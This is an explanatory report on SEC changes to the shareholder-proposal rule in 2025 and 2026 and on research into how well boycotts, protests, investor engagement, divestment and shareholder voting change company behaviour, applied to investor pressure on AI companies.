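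In 2020 the SEC raised the support a shareholder proposal needs before its topic can be resubmitted, from 3% to 5% on the first vote, from 6% to 15% on the second and from 10% to 25% after that. A company may exclude a topic that falls short, but only while the last vote on it falls within the previous three calendar years. Alphabet could therefore exclude the training-data proposal, which won about 12% on its second vote in 2026, until its 2030 meeting. Under the old thresholds, the same proposal could have returned every year.

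Until November 2025, SEC staff reviewed disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company had to give its reasons at least 80 days before it filed its voting papers. It usually also asked staff for a "no-action" letter, which confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement against it. The letters were not binding, and only a court could settle the question, but both sides usually accepted the result. Companies made more than 378 no-action requests in the 2025 season (Ising, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*). The system suited small shareholders who filed proposals, because the company had to prove its case and neither side had to go to court.

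### The changes since February 2025

The first change affected the largest investors, who can use a short disclosure form only while they are not trying to influence control of a company. Under the February 2025 guidance, an investor may lose this right if it presses managers for a particular change, for instance by making its vote for directors depend on that change. It would then have to file a longer form and keep it up to date, a heavy burden for an index manager with large stakes in many companies. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies, and when they resumed, they took more care to present themselves as listeners and not to make demands.

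On 17 November 2025 SEC staff stopped answering most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, citing the backlog after a long government shutdown. A company that stated it had a reasonable basis for an exclusion could still get a "no objection" letter, but staff did not check the claim. Keel, May and colleagues report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that staff stopped sending those letters too on 14 August 2026. Companies must still notify the SEC and the filer when they plan to exclude a proposal, but SEC staff will not tell them whether the exclusion is justified.

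Staff at first made one exception and still answered requests from companies arguing that state law did not allow a proposal. Companies made this argument about 38 times in ten years and won four times, according to DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025). But in October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that Delaware law might give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals, which by some estimates are about 98% of all proposals. He said he had "high confidence" that staff would accept this argument if a lawyer's opinion supported it. Since August 2026 staff have not answered these requests either, so a company that uses the argument may have to defend it in court.

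On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers, whose title refers to "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated" advisers. It directs SEC chairman Paul Atkins to consider revising or rescinding rules that conflict with the order's purpose, including Rule 14a-8 on shareholder proposals. The SEC had helped make these firms powerful. Under a rule it adopted in 2003, a fund manager with a conflict of interest could show that it had voted properly by following an independent firm's advice. The order itself changed no rules, and its effect on the advisers is hard to measure. ISS backed far fewer environmental and social proposals in 2026 than in 2021, but politicians had been attacking the advisers since well before the order.

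On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. Investor groups had already petitioned the SEC to keep most of the rule, ESG Dive reported. According to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder activist's briefing for meetings with members of Congress, the public could comment until 20 November and the commissioners could take a final vote before the main 2027 meeting season. Rule 14a-8 was still in force at the start of December.

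Investors must submit proposals at least 120 days before the anniversary of the date the company sent out the previous year's voting papers, so the deadline falls in December for a company that sends its papers in April. McRitchie therefore wants the current rule to govern proposals that investors have already submitted. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) cites experts who say a lawsuit could delay the change.

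### What happened in the 2026 season

By one count, investors submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down 17% from 951 in 2025. The 2025 baseline is uncertain, however, because Ising and colleagues refer to "more than 802" proposals that year. The new procedure probably does not explain the whole decline. Some filers may have expected companies to exclude their proposals, but others may have been discouraged by several years of falling support.

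Ising and colleagues say that after staff review ended, companies excluded fewer proposals than before, while more filers sued. A company could no longer point to a staff letter if its shareholders objected, so excluding a proposal carried more legal and reputational risk. Many companies apparently found it easier to hold a vote they expected to win.

Amazon, by contrast, sought to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none of them went to a vote. In 2025, when staff still reviewed such requests, four of the proposals it challenged survived. The proposals differed between the two years, so staff might have allowed some of the 2026 exclusions, but given their 2025 decisions, they probably would not have allowed all seven. One of the seven was on responsible AI, so the change has already kept at least one AI question from a vote.

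### What state law would put in its place

If the SEC rescinds the rule, who may file will depend on where a company is incorporated. Texas has set limits that companies can adopt, while Delaware, where Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic are incorporated, has not settled most of these questions.

| | Stock a filer needs | How the proposal reaches other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 14a-8 | $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one | The company prints it |
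| Delaware law | No minimum in the statute | The filer pays, unless the company's documents say otherwise |
| Texas law, where a company adopts the limits | $1 million, or 3% of the voting stock, for six months | The filer must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes |

The Delaware statute allows "any other proper business" at an annual meeting but does not define the phrase. *The SEC, Delaware and the High Stakes for Investors on Advisory Shareholder Proposals* (2025) explains that many binding proposals are improper. If advisory proposals were improper too, shareholders could propose little except bylaws about procedure.

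Atkins's argument relies on an article by a Delaware lawyer, who reasons that the state's law gives boards the power to run companies and does not mention a shareholder right to advise them. Defenders of advisory proposals reply that the statute also gives shareholders "incidental" powers, which could include expressing an opinion on matters connected with their votes for directors. *Rule 14a-8 Permits Precatory Proposals* also concludes that Delaware law allows them. The statute can support either reading. The SEC could ask the Delaware Supreme Court to decide, as it did in 2008 over a bylaw on election expenses, but the outcome would be uncertain.

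Even if Delaware law allows advisory proposals, it does not clearly oblige a company to print them in its proxy statement. An investor could still raise one at the meeting, but most shareholders will have voted by then. To reach them in time, the investor would have to send out its own voting papers. Two labour organisations did this in 2024 at Warrior Met Coal, a mining company, sending papers to the holders of at least half the shares. Under a related rule, 14a-4(c), the company then had to list their five advisory proposals on its own proxy card if it wanted to vote its shareholders' proxies on them.

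The SEC also proposes to change that rule. A company could leave a proposal off its card and still vote on it with the proxies it had collected, except those from shareholders who ticked a box to withhold permission. If holders of 80% of the votes returned the company's card, and holders of a quarter of those votes ticked the box, management could cast 60% of all the votes against the proposal, whatever the shareholders who held them thought of it. The result would be a poor guide to shareholders' opinions, as it already is at Alphabet because of the founders' votes. The SEC says the box gives shareholders more control, since they cannot currently opt out, but few are likely to tick a box about a proposal that the card does not list.

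The minimum in Texas is 500 times the smallest federal one. Tesla and SpaceX are Texas companies. It is not yet clear whether a Texas company can apply the state's limits to a proposal that meets the federal requirements. In 1947 a federal appeals court ruled that a company could not use its bylaws to keep a qualifying proposal off the ballot, though Atkins argues that companies may set their own procedural standards. If the SEC rescinds the federal rule, companies that want the higher threshold will no longer face this legal obstacle.

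Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, which seems to have neither limits like those in Texas nor a state rule requiring companies to print advisory proposals. Shareholders who file proposals at Microsoft would depend mainly on the company's bylaws and goodwill. Amazon also has its headquarters in Washington, but Delaware law governs its meetings.

States might also compete to attract companies by restricting shareholders. Webb and Gambetta report that market participants fear a "race to bottom". Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, welcomes the competition and expects it to produce sensible new rules. Executives and directors usually initiate a change in a company's legal home, so states have more reason to please them than to please a fund with $2,000 of stock. Shareholders generally vote on such moves, so large investors could resist, but they could not outvote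 a controlling founder.

### The SEC's case and the replies to it

The SEC's main argument is that it never had the authority to adopt the rule. In 1934 Congress gave it the power to regulate how companies ask for shareholders' votes. The SEC now says that power lets it demand accurate information but not decide what shareholders may vote on, which is a matter for the states. When it adopted the rule in 1942, it reasoned that voting papers would mislead shareholders if they left out a proposal that managers knew was coming. A federal appeals court accepted in 1947 that the SEC had the authority, and the agency has amended the rule many times since. This history favours opponents of the SEC's argument, although a court today might read the law more narrowly.

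The legal argument also affects how long the change would last. A future SEC could restore a rule that this one had dropped for policy reasons, just as successive administrations have reversed each other's guidance. If a court agreed that the agency lacked authority, only Congress could bring the rule back, and it might not want to, since the House of Representatives passed a bill to repeal the rule in September 2024. McRitchie says even some supporters of rescission would like a federal law on proposals.

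The SEC (2026) also argues that the rule's benefits have not appeared in practice, and that the rule has discouraged states from writing their own. According to McRitchie, the SEC expects rescission to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. By that estimate, the 13 proposals Amazon received in 2026 would have cost it about $640,000 in total. That is a tiny sum for Amazon, but $49,000 would be a noticeable expense for a small company, and directors' and executives' time may matter more than the legal fees.

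McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's value, and an SEC staff study that found a gain of about 0.5% from "proxy access", which lets large long-term shareholders put their own candidates on the company's proxy card. At a company worth $1 billion, a 1.3% gain would be $13 million, far more than the cost of a proposal. But these studies concern shareholders' rights and do not show that a report on AI and human rights would raise a company's value. Investors have not passed an AI proposal whose effect could be measured.

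Critics also complain that a few people use the rule for political ends. Five individuals submitted about 55% of all proposals in 2023, but that isn't evidence of political motives, because the most active filer, John Chevedden, mostly writes about voting rules and board structure. Conservative groups also use the rule, and some want to keep it. Critics have a stronger case that many social proposals have little to do with a company's returns, though filers argue that ignoring social risks can cost companies money.

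Critics also commonly object that shareholder proposals win little support. This applies to AI proposals, which typically win about 10% of the vote. Opponents of rescission reply that unpopular ideas can gain ground over time and that advisory votes have changed how companies work. At General Motors in 1970, for example, two activist proposals won less than 3%, but within months the company appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on environmental and social questions. A public campaign surrounded the vote, so these changes cannot be attributed to the proposals alone.

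The evidence that shareholder pressure works is stronger in corporate governance. In 2005 few companies required directors to win a majority of votes, but after shareholders filed hundreds of proposals, nearly 90% of the S&P 500 had adopted such a standard by 2017. Companies responded partly because directors who ignored shareholders risked losing votes. Since 2000 the proxy adviser ISS has generally opposed directors who ignore a proposal that won a majority, and its rival Glass Lewis now expects some response once support passes 30%. The 26% vote at Microsoft in 2025 fell just short of that, so AI proposals have not yet created the kind of pressure that made the governance campaigns effective.

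### What investors could use instead

Opponents of rescission argue that investors who cannot file proposals will have to oppose directors or sue. Some already have. During the 2025 government shutdown, Microsoft excluded a proposal from Chevedden without waiting for SEC staff to reply, saying the proposal had arrived late. He then urged shareholders to vote against the chair of the governance committee, according to BCLP's *Shareholder proposal strategies during government shutdown or post-shutdown bottleneck*. He made the appeal in a notice published by the SEC, which proposed in September 2026 to stop accepting such notices. If it does, campaigners will have to find other ways to spread their arguments.

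A vote against a director is an imprecise way to ask for a report, because other shareholders cannot tell whether the investor objects to AI, pay or the director's competence. Many shareholders who want more information will also not want to remove anyone. The February 2025 guidance also discourages the largest holders from linking their votes for directors to specific demands. They can still vote against a director, but they have to be careful about what they tell the company first. At companies with a controlling founder, neither a director vote nor an advisory proposal can force a change, but the proposal at least shows what outside shareholders think about a particular issue.

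When a company excludes a shareholder proposal, the filer can sue to enforce Rule 14a-8 instead of relying on SEC staff review. Most filers who did so in 2026 won an injunction or a settlement. If the SEC rescinds the rule, later filers will have no federal right to enforce and would need to base a claim on state law or a company's own documents.

Those documents could give shareholders a new route. Ising and colleagues suggest that companies might adopt "proposal access" bylaws with clear conditions, such as a larger minimum stake and a cap on the number of proposals. Proxy access is an encouraging precedent. After a court struck down a federal rule on it in 2011, many companies introduced it voluntarily, and the share of S&P 500 companies offering it rose from less than 1% in 2014 to 85% in 2024. But shareholders won much of that change by filing proposals under Rule 14a-8, which they could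 not do after rescission. Boards can also often amend bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a board that granted proposal access might be able to withdraw it.

The changes would have less effect on hedge funds and other investors who can pay for their own campaigns. A fund that wants faster AI growth can still seek board seats, as Starboard Value did at TripAdvisor, but a religious order that wants a report on human rights usually cannot afford such a campaign. Rescission would therefore probably shift investor pressure further towards financial returns.

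Some investors are asking companies to commit, before the rule disappears, to preserving shareholders' proposal rights. The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the training-data proposal at Alphabet, filed proposals seeking this commitment at Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft settled with the group and agreed to preserve those rights through 2027, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The group had filed at Procter & Gamble before 1 May, months before the SEC published its plan.

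The value of Microsoft's promise depends on its exact terms. It is unclear whether the company kept the right to exclude proposals on the existing thirteen grounds, or whether the promise covers proposals for the December 2027 annual meeting. Settlements of this kind resemble contracts, so the National Legal and Policy Center may be the only shareholder that can enforce the promise. The Catholic order that filed the human rights proposals did not negotiate the agreement but would benefit from it, perhaps for only one more meeting.

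## What large studies found about boycotts, protest, engagement and divestment

There are only a few AI cases, and people remember them partly because they produced results. Studies of hundreds or thousands of campaigns in other industries found that companies concede to about a quarter of the boycotts that reach the national press, and to about one in eight private requests on environmental or social matters. Selling shares has almost no effect on a company's costs. But AI companies differ from most of those studied in that founders often control the votes, investors are eager to own the shares, some products are hard to replace, and governments are important customers.

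### Boycotts

Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied why some boycotted companies give in (King, 2008, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*). About 25% of the companies did. They conceded most often when the boycott got a lot of press coverage, and coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently declined, as King (2011) recalls in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*.

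The 2011 study covers 133 boycotts of listed companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. King compared each target's share price with what its past relationship with the market would predict. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage. For Alphabet, which was worth $4.4 trillion in 2026, a 0.5% fall would be $22 billion, though every company in the sample was far smaller.

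Campaigners got more press coverage if they had a formal organisation, held demonstrations or recruited celebrities, but none of this made the initial fall in the share price larger. The fall depended more on the target, and was larger for big companies and smaller for those with spare cash or little debt. Companies high on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired lost less at first, but the press then gave boycotts against them 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against unranked companies. An admired company whose reputation has begun to slip may therefore be the most promising target.

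Lost sales seldom explain why companies make concessions. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*. The sociologist Sarah Soule lists some exceptions in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021), her slides for a debate with King. Sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million of sales in a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. These examples may not be typical, because Soule chose them to argue that movements do improve companies' behaviour.

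The 25% figure is too high for an ordinary boycott, because King studied only boycotts that a national newspaper had reported. If one boycott in five gets such coverage and the others all fail, the overall success rate is 5%. QuitGPT got national coverage, so comparing it with King's sample is reasonable, but OpenAI has no public share price for a boycott to lower. ChatGPT's users can leave easily, whereas a business that runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud would find it much harder.

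Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research showing that politicians returned a larger share of campaign contributions from boycotted companies, apparently to distance themselves. In most industries, then, a boycott might also put government business at risk. But a company that gave in to a boycott over military AI might lose more government business than one that ignored it, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing its terms.

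### Protests and share prices

Investors also react to protests, at least briefly. King (2021) cited earlier work with Soule on 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported in *The New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. From 20 trading days before each protest to five days after, the companies' shares did about 1% worse than expected. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other important company news, the shortfall was 0.4%.

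The subject of a protest mattered more than its size. Shares did about four percentage points worse after protests about labour, and more than five points worse after protests about consumer issues, than after protests on other subjects. The numbers of protesters and organisations involved made no detectable difference, nor did the presence of a boycott. Longer newspaper articles were associated with larger falls in share price, while companies that had already received a lot of press coverage had smaller falls.

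King and Soule started measuring 20 days before each protest because some investors hear of a protest before it happens. But this also picks up the effect of whatever provoked the protest. If a scandal lowers the share price and leads to a protest a week later, the measured effect of the protest includes that fall. Over just two days, the day before the protest and the day itself, the shortfall was about 0.3%, which is probably closer to the effect of the protests themselves.

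The effect may be even smaller at AI companies. The press covers them constantly, so investors learn little from a protest. Most recent demonstrations also concerned war or catastrophic risk rather than customers or working conditions. A controlling founder can also ignore a small fall in the share price, and Zuckerberg kept spending on AI after a much larger fall in 2025.

In another project, King found that shareholder activism affects a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts do. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* attributes this to analysts, who think shareholders have inside knowledge and so treat disputes with them as a sign of lasting risk. If so, a shareholder proposal that is certain to lose may still be worth filing. But the analysts who follow AI companies may care more about growth than about a proposal with 10% support.

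### Private requests

Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li obtained the records of one large asset manager that regularly pressed companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The manager used letters, votes, emails, phone calls and conversations with executives (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015). *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the results for 2,152 series of contacts with 613 listed American companies between 1999 and 2009.

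The manager recorded success in 18% of the series. Governance requests, on subjects such as board structure, succeeded 24% of the time. Environmental and social requests succeeded only 13% of the time and took more contacts. Success took a year and a half on average. It was more likely if the company cared about its reputation, had the capacity to change and had already agreed to an earlier request. Help from other investors also made success more likely, especially on environmental and social requests. The Swiss research centre E4S, which reviewed later work by Dimson's team, adds that investors who collaborate save money by not duplicating each other's research (E4S, 2022).

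In the year after an investor first contacted a company, its shares did 2.3% better than those of similar companies, and 7.1% better when the investor's request succeeded. Failed requests had no effect on the share price. In an earlier draft, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012) put these gains at 1.8% and 4.4%, so the estimates depend a good deal on the method. The gains also do not prove that agreeing to a request makes a company more valuable, since well-run companies may be both more willing to agree and more likely to do well.

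The 18% success rate has a similar problem. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, point out that asset managers want to look effective and often have good access to executives, so the managers can ask for changes a company already plans to make and then record a success. The same doubt applies to Altimeter's letter to Meta, which asked for job cuts soon after Zuckerberg had told staff to expect a restructuring.

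The most encouraging result for AI is that reputation and the capacity to change both help, since the largest developers have plenty of each. But the 13% rate comes from a period before founder control became common among large technology companies, and a founder with most of the votes has less reason to negotiate. The largest investors have also become more careful about making demands since the SEC revised its guidance in 2025.

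### A randomised test of letters

Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel avoided this problem by working with an index provider, a firm that designs the lists of shares that funds copy. Under the provider's published rules, companies without an approved climate target would lose weight in its climate indexes each year and drop out by 2030. The targets had to meet the standards of the Science Based Targets initiative, an independent nonprofit that keeps a public register.

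The provider had 1,227 companies without a target but could write to only 300, so Heeb and Kölbel chose which ones at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to each company's board chair. The letter explained the rule, asked the company to commit to a target by the end of the year and offered to discuss it. A year later, Heeb and Kölbel checked the public register.

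In Heeb and Kölbel (2025), 63 of the 300 companies that received a letter had set or promised a target (21.0%), compared with 146 of the other 927 (15.7%). If the letters had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The letters raised a company's chance of committing by an estimated one-third, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 64%.

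The experiment also shows that an investor's own success rate can overstate its influence. Of the 300 companies that received letters, 63 committed, but about 47 (15.7%) would probably have done so anyway, so the letters persuaded about 16. An investor who sent the same letters without a comparison group could have claimed credit for all 63, almost four times the real effect.

Kölbel and Heeb (2024), in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper they have since updated, report that the gap grew to 6.4 percentage points within two years. They also find that the letters reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years, with no detectable effect on company value. The 18% is surprisingly large. If the letter led only about six companies in every hundred to adopt a target, and all six stopped emitting entirely, average emissions per company would fall by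 only about 6%. The letters may also have led other companies to cut emissions, the estimate could be imprecise, or companies may have changed how they report emissions.

The letters came from an index provider, not from shareholders. Funds directly tracking its climate indexes held only about $100 million, although investors with trillions of dollars had licensed the indexes. Heeb and Kölbel left out 63 companies that a big investor coalition was already pressing, including some of the largest emitters. They warn that the result may not hold unless the request is affordable, the sender is prominent and the threat to sell is credible.

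An AI version of the letter would be hard to write. No register of AI safety targets has comparable standing, so a company could promise "responsible AI" and no one could check whether it had kept the promise. The threat of exclusion from an index would also be weaker, because few investors would want an index without Alphabet or Microsoft. A letter on a smaller matter, such as publishing safety reports on time, would be closer to the experiment's conditions.

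### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the 12 seats on the oil company's board. Although this is one case rather than a large study, it is the best-known board contest over climate change. It shows that a challenger can win board seats with very little stock if other shareholders support it.

The fund's argument was mainly financial. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion in 2020, and Engine No. 1 said the company had spent too much on projects with poor returns and lacked a credible plan for a world that used less oil. Large public pension funds in California and New York supported the challenge. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for some of the fund's candidates, which probably decided the result. In *Between Promise and Power*, Matera (2025) considers the campaign an example of how younger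 investors' values can combine with the pursuit of profit.

The new directors were a minority on the board. They may have improved how Exxon chose its projects, but the contest did not turn the company away from oil. In January 2022 Exxon announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the much larger emissions from burning its products. In 2024 it bought Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion, and sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off its ballot. By then oil prices had recovered, which removed much of the financial complaint that had united the fund's supporters.

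No challenger could repeat this at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic without the founders' votes. It would be legally possible at Microsoft or Amazon, but a challenger would need to persuade investors that the company was badly run as well as careless about AI, which is difficult while profits are growing. A contest would be more likely to succeed after an expensive AI failure, or if shareholders concluded that the company had wasted money on data centres.

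### Why selling shares barely raises a company's costs

Campaigners for divestment hope that selling a company's shares will lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital, the return that investors require before they will fund it. Some projects would then no longer be worth doing. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this reasoning but calculate that the effect is tiny.

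In one model of divestment, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares and the rest care only about risk and return. Every share must have an owner, so the others must buy what the first group sells. If 2% of investors refuse, the remaining 98% each need to hold only about 2% more of the dirty shares. They want a slightly lower price because their portfolios become less balanced. But dirty and clean shares mostly rise and fall together, so the extra risk and the discount are both small.

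Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) estimate the increase in the cost of capital of dirty companies, relative to clean ones, by multiplying four numbers:

- the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets (6% a year)
- the dirty companies' share of the market (27%)
- the share of investors who refuse, divided by the share who do not (0.02 ÷ 0.98)
- one minus the square of the correlation between dirty and clean shares (1 − 0.93²)

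The result is about 0.0045 of a percentage point, or 0.45 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44; the difference comes from rounding. Suppose a targeted company wants to build a $10 billion data centre and investors require an 8% return, or $800 million a year. The table applies the same formula to larger groups of investors and assumes the targeted company bears the whole increase.

| Investors who refuse the shares | Increase in cost of capital | Extra return required on $10 billion |
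|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 percentage points | $0.45 million a year |
| 33% | 0.11 percentage points | $11 million a year |
| 80% | 0.88 percentage points | $88 million a year |

An extra $450,000 a year would not stop a company from building a $10 billion data centre. The 33% in the second row is the highest estimate of socially responsible investors' share of the market. It comes from industry groups with a reason to exaggerate, and even a share that large would have only a modest effect. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that such investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect.

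They also checked the prediction against share prices. When companies joined an index of socially responsible American shares, their prices rose by only about 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A survey by Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, shows that most academic experts are similarly sceptical of green funds. The median retail investor thought that €10,000 in such a fund would offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The experts' median answer was 2%, and their most common answer was zero. The survey collected opinions and did not separately measure the funds' impact.

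The model leaves out publicity, which may be the main purpose of an announced sale. It also assumes that buyers have no doubts about the company, but a sale by a respected fund might make them wonder what the fund knows. Heeb and Kölbel's letters worked, so firms do not always treat exclusion from an index as trivial. Managers may have overestimated the financial threat, or cared more about the embarrassment of being dropped.

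A single AI company may be somewhat more exposed than the broad group in the model, because its shares are more volatile and follow the rest of the market less closely. Suppose the target makes up 6% of the market, has a correlation of 0.7 with other shares and is twice as volatile as the market. If 2% of investors refuse to hold it, the fuller version of the formula gives an increase of about 1.5 basis points, or only $1.5 million a year on $10 billion. High demand for AI shares would make this effect smaller, since plenty of investors are waiting to buy.

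Berk and van Binsbergen are more hopeful about money that goes directly to a company, but mainly when it funds a useful project that would otherwise lose money. Refusing to fund a profitable project does little, because someone else will fund it. By this reasoning, investors who want safer AI would achieve more by paying for safety work that nobody else will fund than by boycotting an OpenAI share sale. A boycott may work better when a company cannot quickly replace its investors, as OpenAI apparently could not in 2025.

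### When voting does better than selling

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use a theoretical model to compare selling shares with voting. Each company in the model can pay to become clean, which benefits society if it prevents more harm than it costs. They conclude that a vote produces the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people.

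Suppose it would cost a company $100 million to become clean, and this would prevent $150 million of harm. An investor who owns one-millionth of the company would lose $100, while society would gain a net $50 million. If she values other people's welfare at only one hundred-thousandth of her own, that gain is worth $500 to her, so she votes for the change. The vote makes every shareholder pay a share of the clean-up, so she does not have to fund it alone.

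An investor who sells acts alone and gives up some return or diversification for a small effect on the company. Selfish investors then undo part of that effect by buying the cheaper shares. If even the most public-spirited investors won't bear most of the clean-up cost, nobody sells and companies don't clean up. Broccardo and colleagues find that selling can also make society worse off, by pushing companies into changes that cost more than the harm they prevent. Selling does better than voting only if most investors are purely selfish, since they would vote against the change. Even then, it generally falls short of the best result for society.

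These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- the vote is binding
- shareholders own many companies, so that a loss at one hardly affects them
- everyone knows how much harm the company causes
- shareholders vote for the outcome they prefer

AI companies meet few of these conditions. Their shareholders' proposals are usually advisory, experts disagree widely about how much harm AI could do, and fund managers vote on behalf of most savers. Where a founder controls the votes, the mild generosity of other shareholders would not change the result.

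Even at Amazon, which had no controlling founder, shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the face recognition ban. They may have cared only about returns, or they may have believed that the technology did more good than harm. The model does not help distinguish between these explanations.

One of its results is that shareholders reach the same decision when they vote on all their companies at once as when they vote on one. This is relevant to the race between AI developers because, in principle, investors who own every listed developer could vote for all of them to slow down, so that none fell behind the others. In practice, founders could block such a vote at most of those companies.

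### The cage-free egg campaigns

Animal welfare groups have probably won more corporate promises than any other recent movement. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of this work, counts about 3,000 new company policies in ten years. Between 2015 and 2018, campaigners got almost all of the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. They then took the same request to other countries, including Brazil and Thailand.

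The campaigners asked for one specific change by a fixed date. Some groups began with friendly meetings, while others prepared petitions, protests and bad publicity in case a company refused. Each promise made the next one easier to get, because companies could see that their competitors had agreed. The groups also publicly listed each company's promises and checked whether it kept them. By Bollard's count, almost 1,000 companies had kept their promises, or 88% of those whose deadlines had passed.

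These figures come from a funder of the campaigns and depend partly on companies' own reports. Campaigners also choose targets they expect to persuade. Several American states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens during the same period, so some companies would have had to change anyway. But the promises covered many places without such laws, and so many companies probably would not have chosen the same policy within a few years without pressure.

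Cost is probably the main reason the approach may not work as well for AI. A former campaigner at The Humane League, one of the groups involved, argues that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost more than the concession. A food company can estimate the price of cage-free eggs, and the increase affects only one ingredient. An AI developer that delays a model cannot know how far it will fall behind and may fear losing an entire market. Most AI companies also have fewer ordinary customers who could embarrass them than a supermarket does, because much of their income comes from businesses and governments.

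The method therefore suits small, clearly defined requests, such as publishing a safety report on the day of a release or allowing a named outside body to test each model. Campaigners for farmed chickens also persuaded companies to commit to a standard that did not yet exist. The companies promised to use whichever breeds an independent certifier approved after finishing its research. AI campaigners could similarly ask developers to accept future tests from a body that both sides trusted, though a company would have good reason to hesitate to accept tests of unknown difficulty.
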